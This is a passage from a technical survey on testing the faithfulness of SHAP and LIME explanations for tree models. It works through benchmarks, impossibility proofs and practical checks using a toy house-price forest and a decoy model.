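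Surrogate fit is biased towards LIME in the same way, because LIME chooses the line that minimises the weighted squared error. Apart from sampling error and the small ridge penalty, no other linear surrogate with the same inputs can fit better on LIME's own samples and weights. For the large, new house, dividing each SHAP attribution by the feature's distance from its average gives the slopes of another line. SHAP's line matches the forest exactly on that house, while LIME's is off by 8.7, yet SHAP's line has a surrogate fit of 0.93, below LIME's 0.95.

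Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, warn of this bias in their evaluation framework, LEAF. LEAF scores SHAP using the same division, which works badly for a forest when a feature is close to its average. Suppose the average floor area is 120 square metres and SHAP attributes 43.75 thousand dollars to a house's size. Dividing by the difference from the average gives a slope of about 1.1 thousand dollars per square metre for a house of 160 square metres and about 22 thousand for one of 122, though the forest treats the two houses alike. A poor fit may therefore reflect the division more than the attributions.

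### The TreeExplainer benchmark

Lundberg and colleagues reported a much broader comparison when they introduced TreeExplainer, their software for TreeSHAP. They used 21 metrics to score eight explanation methods on three types of model and three data sets, one about kidney disease and two synthetic. TreeExplainer performed best on all three data sets.

Three of the metrics are little help in judging whether one explanation describes a model's behaviour better than another. One is running time, which favours an algorithm built for trees over methods that treat the model as a black box. The other two are local accuracy and guaranteed consistency, which exact Shapley values have by design.

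The other 18 metrics hide or keep features according to their attributions and measure how the output changes. Lundberg and colleagues hid features in three ways: by inserting the mean, by sampling values independently of the other features, and by imputation. This variety makes the result more convincing than success on a single test, because imputation avoids the unrealistic rows that the other two methods can create. But all 18 metrics work on the same general idea as SHAP, which also hides features and records the change. Interventional SHAP hides them by independent sampling, as some of the metrics do. The metrics did not match TreeExplainer exactly, because it used the path-dependent version of SHAP by default at the time.

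The chart of results also makes it hard to judge how large the advantage was, because it rescales every metric for each model to run from the worst method to the best. A tiny difference therefore looks as large as a huge one. In a separate study, Lundberg and colleagues compared explanations of simple models with the ones that people agreed on in 12 scenarios. The Shapley methods matched all 12, but this is only evidence that people find the explanations plausible.

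The benchmark gives good reason to prefer TreeExplainer to Saabas's older heuristic and to slow, noisy sampling methods, but it is weaker evidence that SHAP is more faithful than methods designed to measure something else.

### Do the tests agree with one another?

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests of faithfulness can prefer different explanations, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features and an output of 20. They compare three explanations using infidelity and two simpler tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top features, in this case two, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features.

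| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each test. The model's output never falls when a feature is switched on, so this result doesn't depend on strange behaviour. The first explanation has zero infidelity because it lists the exact effect of removing each feature alone. But features can matter more together than alone, and only the other two tests measure those joint effects.

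Results on real models are similar. Sithakoul and colleagues scored six methods on a neural network that predicted diamond prices. Saliency, which reports the model's gradient, had by far the lowest faithfulness correlation, at 0.302, against 0.884 for sampled Shapley values. Yet it had slightly the best infidelity score (0.098 against 0.102), because their infidelity test adds random noise and treats attributions as slopes, which is what gradients are.

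In LEAF's main example, a random forest uses ten features to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine. Amparore and colleagues kept only the top four features of each explanation.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fit near the row | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Match with the prediction itself | 0.78 | 0.949 |

SHAP also did better on a test of whether an explanation can guide action. The test uses the explanation to find the smallest change to the person's data that should bring them to the boundary between the two classes, then checks how close the forest's prediction is to that boundary after the change. Amparore and colleagues conclude that surrogate fit doesn't measure how well an explanation serves this purpose. At least for this person, a fit score of 0.375 would have been a poor reason to reject the change found using SHAP.

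Pereira and colleagues' results also depend on the test. On the test where feature ablation scored highest, it averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 across groups of models with similar accuracy, while KernelSHAP averaged between 0.21 and 0.57 and LIME between −0.10 and 0.50. On a second faithfulness test, which removes features in order of attribution, the three methods scored almost the same, with 0.488, 0.500 and 0.495 in one typical group.

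LIME was the most stable method when Pereira and colleagues slightly changed the input, despite its low faithfulness scores. They ran LIME with only 200 samples and a very narrow bandwidth of 0.1, and they think such settings may explain its erratic faithfulness. These results are therefore a poor guide to how LIME performs with its default settings.

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, set out to compare the metrics themselves. They explained linear models and neural networks on five tabular classification data sets, using three explanation methods with four kinds of reference data each. They then ranked the explanations with three metrics:

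- **Prediction gap:** how much the output changes when noise disturbs the top k features.
- **Ablation:** how quickly the model's accuracy falls as features are disturbed in order of attribution.
- **Bottleneck distance:** how much the overall shape of a set of explanations differs from the shapes that other methods produce.

In an experiment with a known answer, Barr and colleagues took correct explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them among the rows. A sound metric should give steadily worse scores as more explanations end up with the wrong row, but only ablation did.

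The prediction gap also depended on its settings. On a data set of spam emails, one set of explanations scored best when k was 11 or less, another when k was between 12 and 41, and a third when k was larger. With one kind of noise, random numbers scored higher than a real explanation.

Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus among the metrics, but in their list of the best explanations for each data set, the prediction gap and ablation had the same top three, in the same order, on all five data sets. Only bottleneck distance gave different results. It measures how similar an explanation is to the others, so, as Barr and colleagues note, it would probably select a bad explanation if most of the candidates were bad. The clearest disagreement in this study is therefore between the tests that change the input and bottleneck distance, which doesn't change it.

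Shanklin and colleagues think the disagreement arises because a list of attributions can be read as a prediction of how the model's output responds to changes, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the features that matter. Each reading needs a different test, so the choice of test has to depend on how the explanation will be used.

They illustrate the consequences with the reasons that US lenders must give rejected applicants. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. Correcting the applicant's credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named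 problems. If the credit-use entry in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Testing one feature at a time would find the error, but it misses problems when more than one is present and each is enough to trigger a penalty alone. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used Shapley values to fix this flaw. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases.

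### Testing many good models at once

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, apply perturbation tests to regression models, using both SHAP and LIME. Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the correct output. For example, a program for the sine function should return the same value for x and π − x, whatever that value is. Spieker and colleagues defined five relations that should hold between a model's attributions and its predictions, then counted how often those relations failed.

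The same 85 candidate models were trained on each of two data sets. California Housing has 20,640 rows and eight features for predicting house values. Wine Quality has 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements for predicting a quality score. The candidates included linear and polynomial models, kernel methods, forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

Only models with a squared error within 15% of the best entered the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well. On California Housing, 16 models qualified, all of them boosted trees. On Wine Quality, 27 qualified, of which 16 were random forests or closely related tree models and 11 were boosted trees. The models in the final comparison were therefore much less varied than those in the pool.

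To test an explanation, Spieker and colleagues added a fixed amount to one feature and recorded the change in the prediction. The table shows how often each relation failed. For the two relations that compare models, it includes only the pairs to which each relation applies.

| Expected relation | California, SHAP | California, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
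| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
| Changing a feature with almost no attribution has little effect on the prediction or explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features have the same ratio as their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

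SHAP and LIME both ranked the features better than chance. For each row, Spieker and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between the attributions and the changes in the prediction across all features. On California Housing, it averaged 0.626 for SHAP and 0.711 for LIME, while random attributions scored about zero. On Wine Quality, the averages were only 0.290 and 0.313, which they think is because the chemical measurements are correlated.

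The sizes of the attributions were much less reliable than their order. In 33% to 70% of cases, the attributions were not proportional to the features' effects, so a feature with twice the attribution of another often did not have about twice the effect. This matters more in regression than in classification, because users may read the attributions as amounts of money.

The top feature according to SHAP differed for 10% of model pairs on California Housing and 12% on Wine Quality. With LIME, it differed for 3% and less than 0.1%, so nearly all 27 models had the same top feature on Wine Quality. Spieker and colleagues consider two explanations, that one feature really dominates or that LIME hides differences between the models, but their experiment can't show which is right. The second is plausible if they used LIME's default bandwidth, which makes its coefficients close to global averages.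 Models that predict about equally well are likely to have similar global averages even if they treat individual wines differently.

When two models had different top features, they failed the corresponding relation about as often as expected by chance. Each pair has to meet two conditions, so if each condition held half the time, 75% of pairs would fail. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many differences between explanations come from the explainer, not the models. Alternatively, the models may differ in a way that a fixed shift doesn't measure.

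They acknowledge that they tested only 50 rows per data set and chose the size of the shift from preliminary experiments, without fully studying how it affected the results. They also acknowledge that shifted rows may be unrealistic. For tree models, the size of the shift could matter a great deal, as the example of the nine-year-old house shows.

Spieker and colleagues also warn that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is at fault. For example, in the linear price model 100x₁ + 120x₂, SHAP correctly attributes 49 to x₁ and 31.2 to x₂ for the row with x₁ = 0.99 and x₂ = 0.76. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 reduces the prediction by 10, while lowering x₂ by 0.1 reduces it by 12, so SHAP fails the tests of both order and proportionality. LIME passes both because it attributes 50 and 60, in the same ratio as 10 and 12. If x₂ were at its average of 0.5, SHAP would correctly give it zero, but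 lowering it by 0.1 would still reduce the prediction by 12. SHAP would then also fail the test for unimportant features.

Shifting a feature by a fixed amount tests how sensitive the prediction is to that feature, whereas SHAP measures how much the feature contributes to the prediction's difference from the average. LIME's higher rank correlations may partly reflect this difference. Similarly, SHAP's success in the TreeExplainer benchmark may partly reflect the use of tests that hide features the way SHAP does.

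## What can be proved about what an attribution reveals?

A proof can cover every model of a given kind, whereas perturbation tests measure how explanations perform on particular models. Such proofs usually work by finding two models that behave differently but have the same explanation.

Such a pair is easy to build for the house forest. The decoy model in this table also prices houses by size and age.

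| House | Forest | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| large, new | 360 | 360 |
| large, old | 270 | 380 |
| small, new | 260 | 370 |
| small, old | 220 | 0 |
| average | 277.5 | 277.5 |

For the large, new house, the decoy's value function is 370 when only the size is known and 365 when only the age is known. Its interventional SHAP values are

$$\phi_{\text{size}} = \frac{(370-277.5)+(360-365)}{2} = 43.75 \qquad \phi_{\text{age}} = \frac{(365-277.5)+(360-370)}{2} = 38.75$$

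The forest has the same prediction, baseline and SHAP values as the decoy. But making this house small lowers its predicted price by 100 in the forest and raises it by 10 in the decoy. Making it old lowers the predicted price by 90 in the forest and raises it by 20 in the decoy. A seller who has only the SHAP explanation can't tell whether the model would price a smaller house lower or higher.

The decoy's attributions are positive because it predicts a price of zero for the small, old house, which lowers the average for small houses and for old ones. Learning that a house is large therefore raises its expected price by 92.5, even though the decoy predicts a slightly lower price for a large new house than for a small new one.

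LIME gives different numbers for the two models. With the same bins and bandwidth as before, its coefficients for the decoy are

$$\beta_{\text{size}} = \frac{360 + 0.717 \times 380 - 370 - 0}{1.717} = 152.8 \qquad \beta_{\text{age}} = \frac{360 + 0.717 \times 370 - 380 - 0}{1.717} = 142.8$$

For the forest they were 79.1 and 69.1. LIME's coefficient for size has nearly doubled, while the actual effect of size on this house has gone from +100 to −10. The coefficient is an average of the effects of size among new houses (−10) and old ones (380). Two of LIME's results suggest that something is wrong. Its surrogate predicts 428 for a house priced at 360, and the surrogate fit is only 0.54, against 0.95 for the forest. SHAP's attributions, by contrast, add up exactly in both models.

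### What SHAP leaves open

Suppose the seller knows that the price depends only on whether a house is large and whether it is new. The prediction of 360 leaves three unknown prices. The SHAP values add two conditions. Their sum fixes the average prediction, and their difference requires the large, old house to cost exactly 10 more than the small, new one. Every model that meets both conditions has the form

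| House | Price |
|---|---|
| large, old | 270 + t |
| small, new | 260 + t |
| small, old | 220 − 2t |

for some number t. The forest has t = 0 and the decoy has t = 110. SHAP has narrowed the possible models from three unknown numbers to one, but this number decides the direction of change. Making the house small lowers its price by 100 − t, and making it old lowers its price by 90 − t.

The gap widens quickly with more features. A model with thirty yes-or-no features can make over a billion different predictions, but one prediction and its SHAP values give only 31 equations constraining them.

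### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that decoys exist for almost any question about how a model behaves near a row. Their theorem covers every method that is complete (their term for local accuracy) and linear, meaning that in an additive model each feature gets the attribution it would get if its term were the whole model. Interventional SHAP has both properties. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

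They also need some background rows outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models that can behave in any way inside the neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it.

The proof works by adjusting the model where the user isn't looking. Suppose a house has 160 square metres, and 20% of the background houses have between 150 and 170. Two trees use only floor area:

| Floor area (m²) | Rising tree | Falling tree |
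|---|---|---|
| 150–157 | 350 | 370 |
| 157–163 | 360 | 360 |
| 163–170 | 370 | 350 |
| any other | 285 | 285 |

If the outer two bands are equally common, both trees average 360 inside the window and 0.2 × 360 + 0.8 × 285 = 300 overall. Floor area therefore gets an attribution of 60 in both, but five more square metres raise the price in one tree and lower it in the other. Changing the 285 outside the window could produce any other attribution without affecting prices inside it.

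Now suppose a user has a rule for guessing from the attributions whether the price rises or falls. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of being right among falling models, and specificity its lowest chance among rising ones. The rule has to treat the two trees alike. If it answers "falls" with probability p, it is right about the falling tree with probability p and about the rising tree with probability 1 − p. Hence

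$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues state their assumption for continuous functions, but a forest's predictions change in steps. The argument still applies to forests, because the trees above show that steps work just as well, and each tree needs only five leaves. However, it establishes the worst case over all models and doesn't measure how often training produces a misleading model.

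One result concerns averages over models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the data have mean zero. It compares the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. The signs disagree more than a quarter of the time, provided the average of xⁿ is between ½ and 1. When n = 2, the attribution's sign is right at most 71% of the time, while always guessing that the slope is negative would be right 69% of the time.

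Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular data sets and tested whether attributions could show how the output responded when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. KernelSHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better but failed in other cases. The researchers ran LIME without bins and sampled close to the row being explained, so it estimated slopes, which suit a question about small changes. The results are therefore weak evidence about LIME with its default settings, and the experiment included no forests.

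### A decisive feature with no credit

The theorem also applies to attributions of zero, so it isn't safe in general to conclude from a Shapley value near zero that a feature has no effect on the outcome. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues that drew this conclusion about eligibility rules.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) showed that SHAP can misrank features when the inputs are yes or no, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, mention. A very small tree is enough for this to happen. Suppose it prices every small house at 200, large, new ones at 250 and large, old ones at 50, and the four kinds are equally common. The average is 175. For a small, new house, interventional SHAP gives

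$$\phi_{\text{size}} = \frac{(200-175)+(200-225)}{2} = 0 \qquad \phi_{\text{age}} = \frac{(225-175)+(200-200)}{2} = 25$$

The model predicts the same price for a small house whether it is new or old, so age is irrelevant to this prediction. Yet age gets all the credit, even though making the house large would add 50 to the predicted price.

Both numbers are correct under SHAP's definition. Newness raises the expected price when the size is unknown, and size has a positive effect in one order that cancels its negative effect in the other. The example needs only one interaction, so the same result can also occur in a real forest model. A zero attribution for one row is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a feature.

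### When does an explanation rule anything out?

A user might still learn something from an explanation that doesn't settle the direction of change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give this idea a precise form. They start with a class of functions that represents what the user already knows about the model, such as "a tree of depth 3 or less". Learning the prediction leaves the functions in the class that make that prediction, written F_predict. Learning the explanation leaves a smaller set, F_explain. The explanation is informative for a sample size n if, for a random sample S of n rows,

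$$\Pr_S\bigl(F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

where the bar means that only the predictions on S count. In words, there must be some chance of drawing rows for which the explanation excludes a pattern of predictions that was possible before.

By this standard, SHAP is informative in the house example. Before seeing the attributions, the seller could not rule out a model that priced the other three kinds of house at 300 each. Afterwards the seller can, because two of those prices must differ by 10. Günther and colleagues prove the general result for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid.

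Their main theorem on SHAP concerns trees. It assumes continuous features whose distribution has a positive density everywhere, and exact interventional SHAP values.

| What the user knows about the model | SHAP explanation |
|---|---|
| a tree of any depth | uninformative |
| a sum of single-feature trees of any depth | uninformative |
| a tree of depth K or less | informative |

The second row is surprising because SHAP recovers each term of an additive model exactly, up to a constant. But it recovers the term's value only at the explained input. If the term can jump anywhere, that value can't be used to predict the term's value at another input.

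The proof for deep trees uses the way SHAP makes its artificial rows. Each one keeps some values of the explained row, so the attributions depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for rows that share at least one value with the explained row. If a house has an area of 163.4127 square metres, a random sample of other houses will almost certainly contain none with exactly the same area or age. A tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny box around each sampled house and predict anything there, then change its prediction in one more box to restore the average. The SHAP values stay the same, so they are compatible with any pattern of predictions on the sample.

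Limiting the depth removes this freedom, because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. Günther and colleagues choose a sample that uses up every leaf. This determines the tree's predictions over most of the remaining space and forces its average prediction to be high. The true average can be calculated from the SHAP values, which add up to the prediction minus that average. If the two averages conflict, the explanation has ruled out the pattern.

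This positive result is weaker than it looks, because the proof uses only the average prediction. A user who had that average and no attributions could exclude the same patterns. The split between size and age does carry information in the house example, but the theorem doesn't show that. Limited depth doesn't settle the direction of change either, because the forest and the decoy each make the same predictions as trees of depth 2.

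Günther and colleagues state this theorem for single trees and additive models, but the negative result extends to random forests. Every forest makes the same predictions as some larger single tree, and a forest of 500 copies of one tree makes the same predictions as that tree. Without a limit on depth, single trees and forests can therefore represent the same functions.

A real forest has limited depth, since its trees can't have more leaves than training rows. But combining 500 trees of depth 20 into a single tree could require a depth of 10,000, and even for one tree of depth 20 the proof requires a sample of about a million rows. The positive result also doesn't automatically carry over to a smaller class of models, because an explanation that is informative for one class may not be informative for a smaller one. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much a SHAP explanation reveals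 about forests of ordinary size, and Günther and colleagues leave the amount of information as an open question.

The negative proof also depends on the type of column. If every feature is categorical, or floor areas are rounded to the nearest ten square metres, other houses will often share a value with the explained one. The tiny boxes would then change the SHAP values, and the proof would fail.

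Günther and colleagues discuss LIME only as a relative of gradient methods, but the same argument also applies to LIME's default version. Apart from sampling noise, that version's coefficients depend only on the model's average prediction in each box of bins. A deep tree can match any predictions on a finite sample and keep those averages unchanged by adjusting its predictions elsewhere in the same boxes.

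The negative result holds for any finite number of SHAP explanations, because a deep tree can match each one by changing its predictions in a small part of the input space. But the result applies only to ruling out functions with certainty. A user who has seen a thousand explanations might reasonably consider some functions unlikely, and the theory doesn't yet cover this.

SHAP values fail differently when two features are perfectly correlated. Suppose every house is either large and new or small and old, and the user already knows the average prediction. The difference between the SHAP values for size and age then depends entirely on the predicted prices of a large, old house and a small, new one, so the user learns only about houses that don't exist. Günther and colleagues prove this for a grid of feature values with all the data on its diagonal.

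### What can an outsider verify?

A bank's customers can't run its model, but they could compare the predictions and explanations they receive and look for contradictions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, study one such check for classifiers, called consistency, which tests whether rows with the same explanation have the same prediction.

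The consistency check compares rows that share an explanation, so it can't be done if every row gets a different one. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can then look identical on every finite sample, even though one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. They also show that when explanations do repeat, an accurate estimate needs a sample proportional to the number of different explanations. Their bound for keeping the mean squared error below 0.1 is about 400 rows per explanation. LIME with two features and four bins each has 16 possible explanations, so the bound is about 6,500 rows. With thirty features, there are more than 10^18 possible explanations.

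SHAP's attributions and the baseline add up to the prediction, so two inputs with the same baseline and attributions must have the same prediction. This gives SHAP perfect consistency by construction. Yet when Dasgupta and colleagues estimated consistency on six data sets, SHAP scored between 0 and 0.03, because almost no explanation appeared twice. Rounding the SHAP values coarsely raised one score to 0.95 and left another at 0. The scores therefore depend more on the sample than on the method. Perfect consistency is also easy to achieve for a regression model. A program that always attributed the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline to a single feature, such as size, would achieve it.

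Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider a stricter check. They treat an explanation as a simple function together with a region where it should match the model. The auditor has a random sample of rows, with their predictions and explanations, and tries to estimate how often the match is poor. This requires several sampled rows in the same region. If a region holds 0.1% of the data, a sample of 1,000 contains about one row from it. A region that covers half the houses along each of thirty independent features holds less than a billionth of all houses.

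Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditing local explanations becomes harder as the region each one covers shrinks, and conclude that it is practically impossible in many high-dimensional settings. Their proofs are for yes-or-no classifiers, but they note that the lower bounds carry over to regression. Their framework covers LIME but not SHAP, because a SHAP explanation has no region or local function attached.

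Even LIME is only a loose fit, because it doesn't report the region where its explanation applies, and its default bandwidth covers nearly the whole table. An auditor would have plenty of rows to check, but would be checking a nearly global approximation of the model.

Neither result limits someone who has the forest, because they can create as many rows as they need in any region and run the forest on them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise suggest giving a third-party auditor more access to the model.

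### No best surrogate and no stable ranking

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat many explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, as ways of approximating a model with a simpler one. Bilodeau and colleagues describe their paper as showing that every such method has some neighbourhood where its explanation doesn't match the model.

In the house forest, a surrogate that adds separate effects of size and age can match any three of the four prices, but will be wrong by 50 on the fourth. Spreading the error evenly leaves it wrong by 12.5 on all four. The best surrogate therefore depends on which houses it most needs to get right. The same limitation applies to nearly every forest, but it is mild because few people need one linear explanation to be right everywhere.

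Caraker and colleagues' own theorem is about global importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value, and about what happens when someone retrains the model. They want a ranking of features with three properties:

- **Faithful:** it agrees with the importances in each model.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** it places one feature of every pair above the other.

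The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model in the class gives more importance to the first and another gives more importance to the second. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say size above number of rooms, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But some model gives number of rooms more importance, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

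The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so how much it matters in practice depends on how large the reversals are. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the importance of the dominant feature and that of a similar feature whose correlation with it is ρ. At ρ = 0.9 this ratio is 5.3, but the ratios they measured from split counts ranged from 1.3 to 2.5.

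Caraker and colleagues argue informally that, for random forests, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, because each tree is trained independently and no early choice affects the other trees. Two correlated features could still swap ranks from one forest to the next, but with many trees the difference between them should be small. They recommend averaging importances over several models and reporting ties. Someone explaining one particular forest can give up stability, because they don't need a ranking that survives retraining.

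### What extra knowledge restores

Günther and colleagues still consider explanations a helpful heuristic for exploring data or debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They are concerned about high-stakes uses, and propose supplying information about the model along with the explanation.

In the house example, we can calculate how much such information helps. The table shows what a seller could conclude from the SHAP explanation and one further fact about the model.

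| Further fact | Fall in price if small | Fall in price if old |
|---|---|---|
| none | any amount, or a rise | any amount, or a rise |
| every prediction is between 100 and 500 | 40 to 240 | 30 to 230 |
| size and newness never lower a price | 10 to 113 | 0 to 103 |
| size and age don't interact | 87.5 | 77.5 |

A known limit on the model's predictions is enough to rule out the decoy. Users of regression forests often know such a limit, because a forest averages training outcomes and so can't predict a price outside their range. The decoy could be a forest only if the training data included houses with a sale price of zero.

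The last row gives exact answers by assuming that size and age do not interact. In this forest they do interact, and the falls are 100 and 90, so those answers are wrong.

The seller could also find both directions of change without any attributions, by getting two more predictions from the model, one for a small, new house and one for a large, old one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries work more generally if the model's output can't change faster than a known rate. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with a success rate above 90%.

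A forest has no such maximum rate, because its predictions jump, but the effect of changing a single feature can be computed exactly. With the other features held fixed, the prediction can change only at the split points stored in the trees. If 500 trees each split on floor area 40 times, there are at most 20,000 split points, so at most 20,001 predictions are needed to find the forest's predicted price for the house at every floor area.

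## What can a user of SHAP or LIME check in practice?

A user who can run the forest can check more than one who can't. Suppose such a user sees that SHAP assigns 43.75 to size and 38.75 to age for the large, new house, and concludes that a smaller house would be cheaper. The user can add up the attributions, run the explainer again, change its settings, and use the forest to predict the price of a smaller house.

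### Adding up the attributions

The baseline and the SHAP attributions should sum to the prediction, as they do here (277.5 + 43.75 + 38.75 = 360). If the sum doesn't match, the attributions may be for a different row or a different output, such as the logarithm of the price.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, describe a case where this check would help. They trained boosted trees to classify malnutrition in Madagascar, and TreeSHAP gave zero to every feature for some nearly certain predictions. They interpret the zeros to mean that no feature matters when the model is so confident. But correct SHAP values sum to zero only when the explained output equals its average. That could happen if the program was explaining the rarest class, which had 3 of the 253 records and presumably a probability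 near zero for almost every row. Otherwise the zeros are an error, which the user could detect by comparing their sum with the difference between the output and its average.

The check does not test how SHAP divided the 82.5 among the features. The decoy model from the previous section also passes, even though it predicts a higher price for a small, new house than for a large, new one.

LIME's attributions don't necessarily sum to the model's prediction, but its software returns the surrogate's prediction and a measure of how well the surrogate fits. A gap between the surrogate's prediction and the model's as large as the one for the decoy is a good reason to distrust the coefficients.

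### Running the explainer again

Interventional TreeSHAP doesn't sample randomly, so with fixed background data it gives the same numbers on every run. KernelSHAP and LIME do sample, so a user can run them with several random seeds to see how much each attribution varies, and use a run with a much larger sample as a reference. LIME's attributions of 79.1 and 69.1 vary by about 0.35 between runs, so sampling noise is very unlikely to reverse their order.

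Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing each method's result with a larger run of the same method before treating a disagreement between two methods as real. The user should also confirm that both methods explain the same output, define the features the same way, and use the same value function and baseline. Convergence shows only that a program has accurately computed the quantity it targets.

A user can also change the input slightly and check how much the explanation changes. When Ralinirina and colleagues added noise to the rows they were explaining, SHAP's explanations of a random forest scored 0.902 for stability and LIME's scored 0.700, where 1 means no change. They used TreeSHAP for the forest, so only LIME's score includes run-to-run variation. Repeating LIME on the unchanged rows would have separated that variation from the effect of the noise. High stability isn't always good, because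 an explanation should change when a slight change in the input changes the prediction sharply. For example, a predicted price may drop by 90 when the house crosses the forest's age threshold.

### Changing the settings

The main SHAP setting to vary is the background data. The table shows the attributions for the large, new house when the background contains only some kinds of house, in equal numbers.

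| Background houses | Forest: size | Forest: age | Decoy: size | Decoy: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four kinds | 43.75 | 38.75 | 43.75 | 38.75 |
| small only | 87.5 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| large only | 0 | 45 | 0 | −10 |
| old only | 37.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 77.5 |
| new only | 50 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

In the forest, the claim that size matters more than age fails for two of the five backgrounds. Anyone who repeats the claim therefore has to say which houses the comparison includes, but the disagreement isn't an error in SHAP. The claim that large size doesn't lower this house's price holds for all five backgrounds.

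In the decoy, size gets a negative attribution only when all the background houses are new. This background reveals the problem because it holds age fixed, as the user's question does. The attribution is −5, half the true effect of −10, because half the background houses are already large. A user who thought to try this background would have been close to querying the model directly.

A LIME user can vary the bins and the bandwidth, because changing them can make an attribution vanish or change sign. In the house forest, size ranks above age at every bandwidth. In the decoy, LIME's formula gives size a negative coefficient only if a house that differs in one feature has less than 2.6% of the explained house's weight. Such a house has about 64% at the software's default bandwidth, so a user who changes the bandwidth only modestly would miss the problem.

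### Asking the forest

The user's conclusion was about a smaller house, so the user can test it by giving the forest a smaller house. The forest predicts 260 for a small, new house, which is 100 less than before, while the decoy predicts 370, which is 10 more. One extra prediction shows whether the conclusion holds for the model, which no amount of sampling and few changes of background would have shown.

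Querying the model directly is often better because it tests the conclusion itself. A query needs no baseline, bandwidth or rule for dividing interactions, and the answer is in dollars. The user also has to specify the exact change, since "smaller" could mean 150 square metres instead of 160, which leaves this forest's prediction unchanged if the trees split at 120.

If the claim is about houses in general, the user can make the same change to every large house in the data and count how often the predicted price falls. In the house forest, it falls by 100 for new houses and by 50 for old ones. This resembles the metamorphic tests of Spieker and colleagues, except that the user chooses the change to suit the claim.

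Querying a model directly can also involve unrealistic inputs. In the market with no small, new houses, Tree 1 predicts 200 for such a house and the other tree predicts 400, although both fit the data equally well. Each query correctly shows what its tree predicts, but no sale supports either prediction. A forest's prediction doesn't reveal this problem, because every leaf contains training rows, even if none of them resembles the new input. For example, Tree 1's leaf for small houses contains only old houses.

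A direct query involves only one strange row, so the user can see it and look for similar houses in the training data, whereas SHAP averages over many such rows and LIME generates thousands. If there are no similar houses, a different question may be better. Both trees predict 200 for a small, old house, so the user can safely say that the small houses in this market are cheaper, but the price of a small, new one remains a guess.

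The same problem arises whenever columns depend on each other. If the user cuts a house from 160 to 60 square metres but leaves it with six bedrooms, the forest predicts a price for a very odd house. The user can change the number of bedrooms too, but the change in the prediction then reflects both edits. Either test shows how the forest's prediction changes, not whether knocking down an extension would lower the actual sale price.

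### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The first three items describe the question, the next four the method, and the last three the evidence. The table shows what a report on the large, new house might contain.

| Item | For the large, new house |
|---|---|
| model, training and output | two-tree forest; price in thousands of dollars |
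| features and display | size and age, two values each; signed, not rescaled |
| baseline or reference | four kinds of house, equally common; average 277.5 |
| value function or perturbations | interventional |
| path, coalitions or sampling | all four coalitions |
| axioms that hold or fail | all four Shapley axioms hold |
| approximation error and seeds | exact, no seeds |
| sanity check | attributions after retraining on shuffled prices |
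| faithfulness and stability scores | infidelity of 39 when replacing one feature with background averages |
| known failure modes | interaction between size and age |

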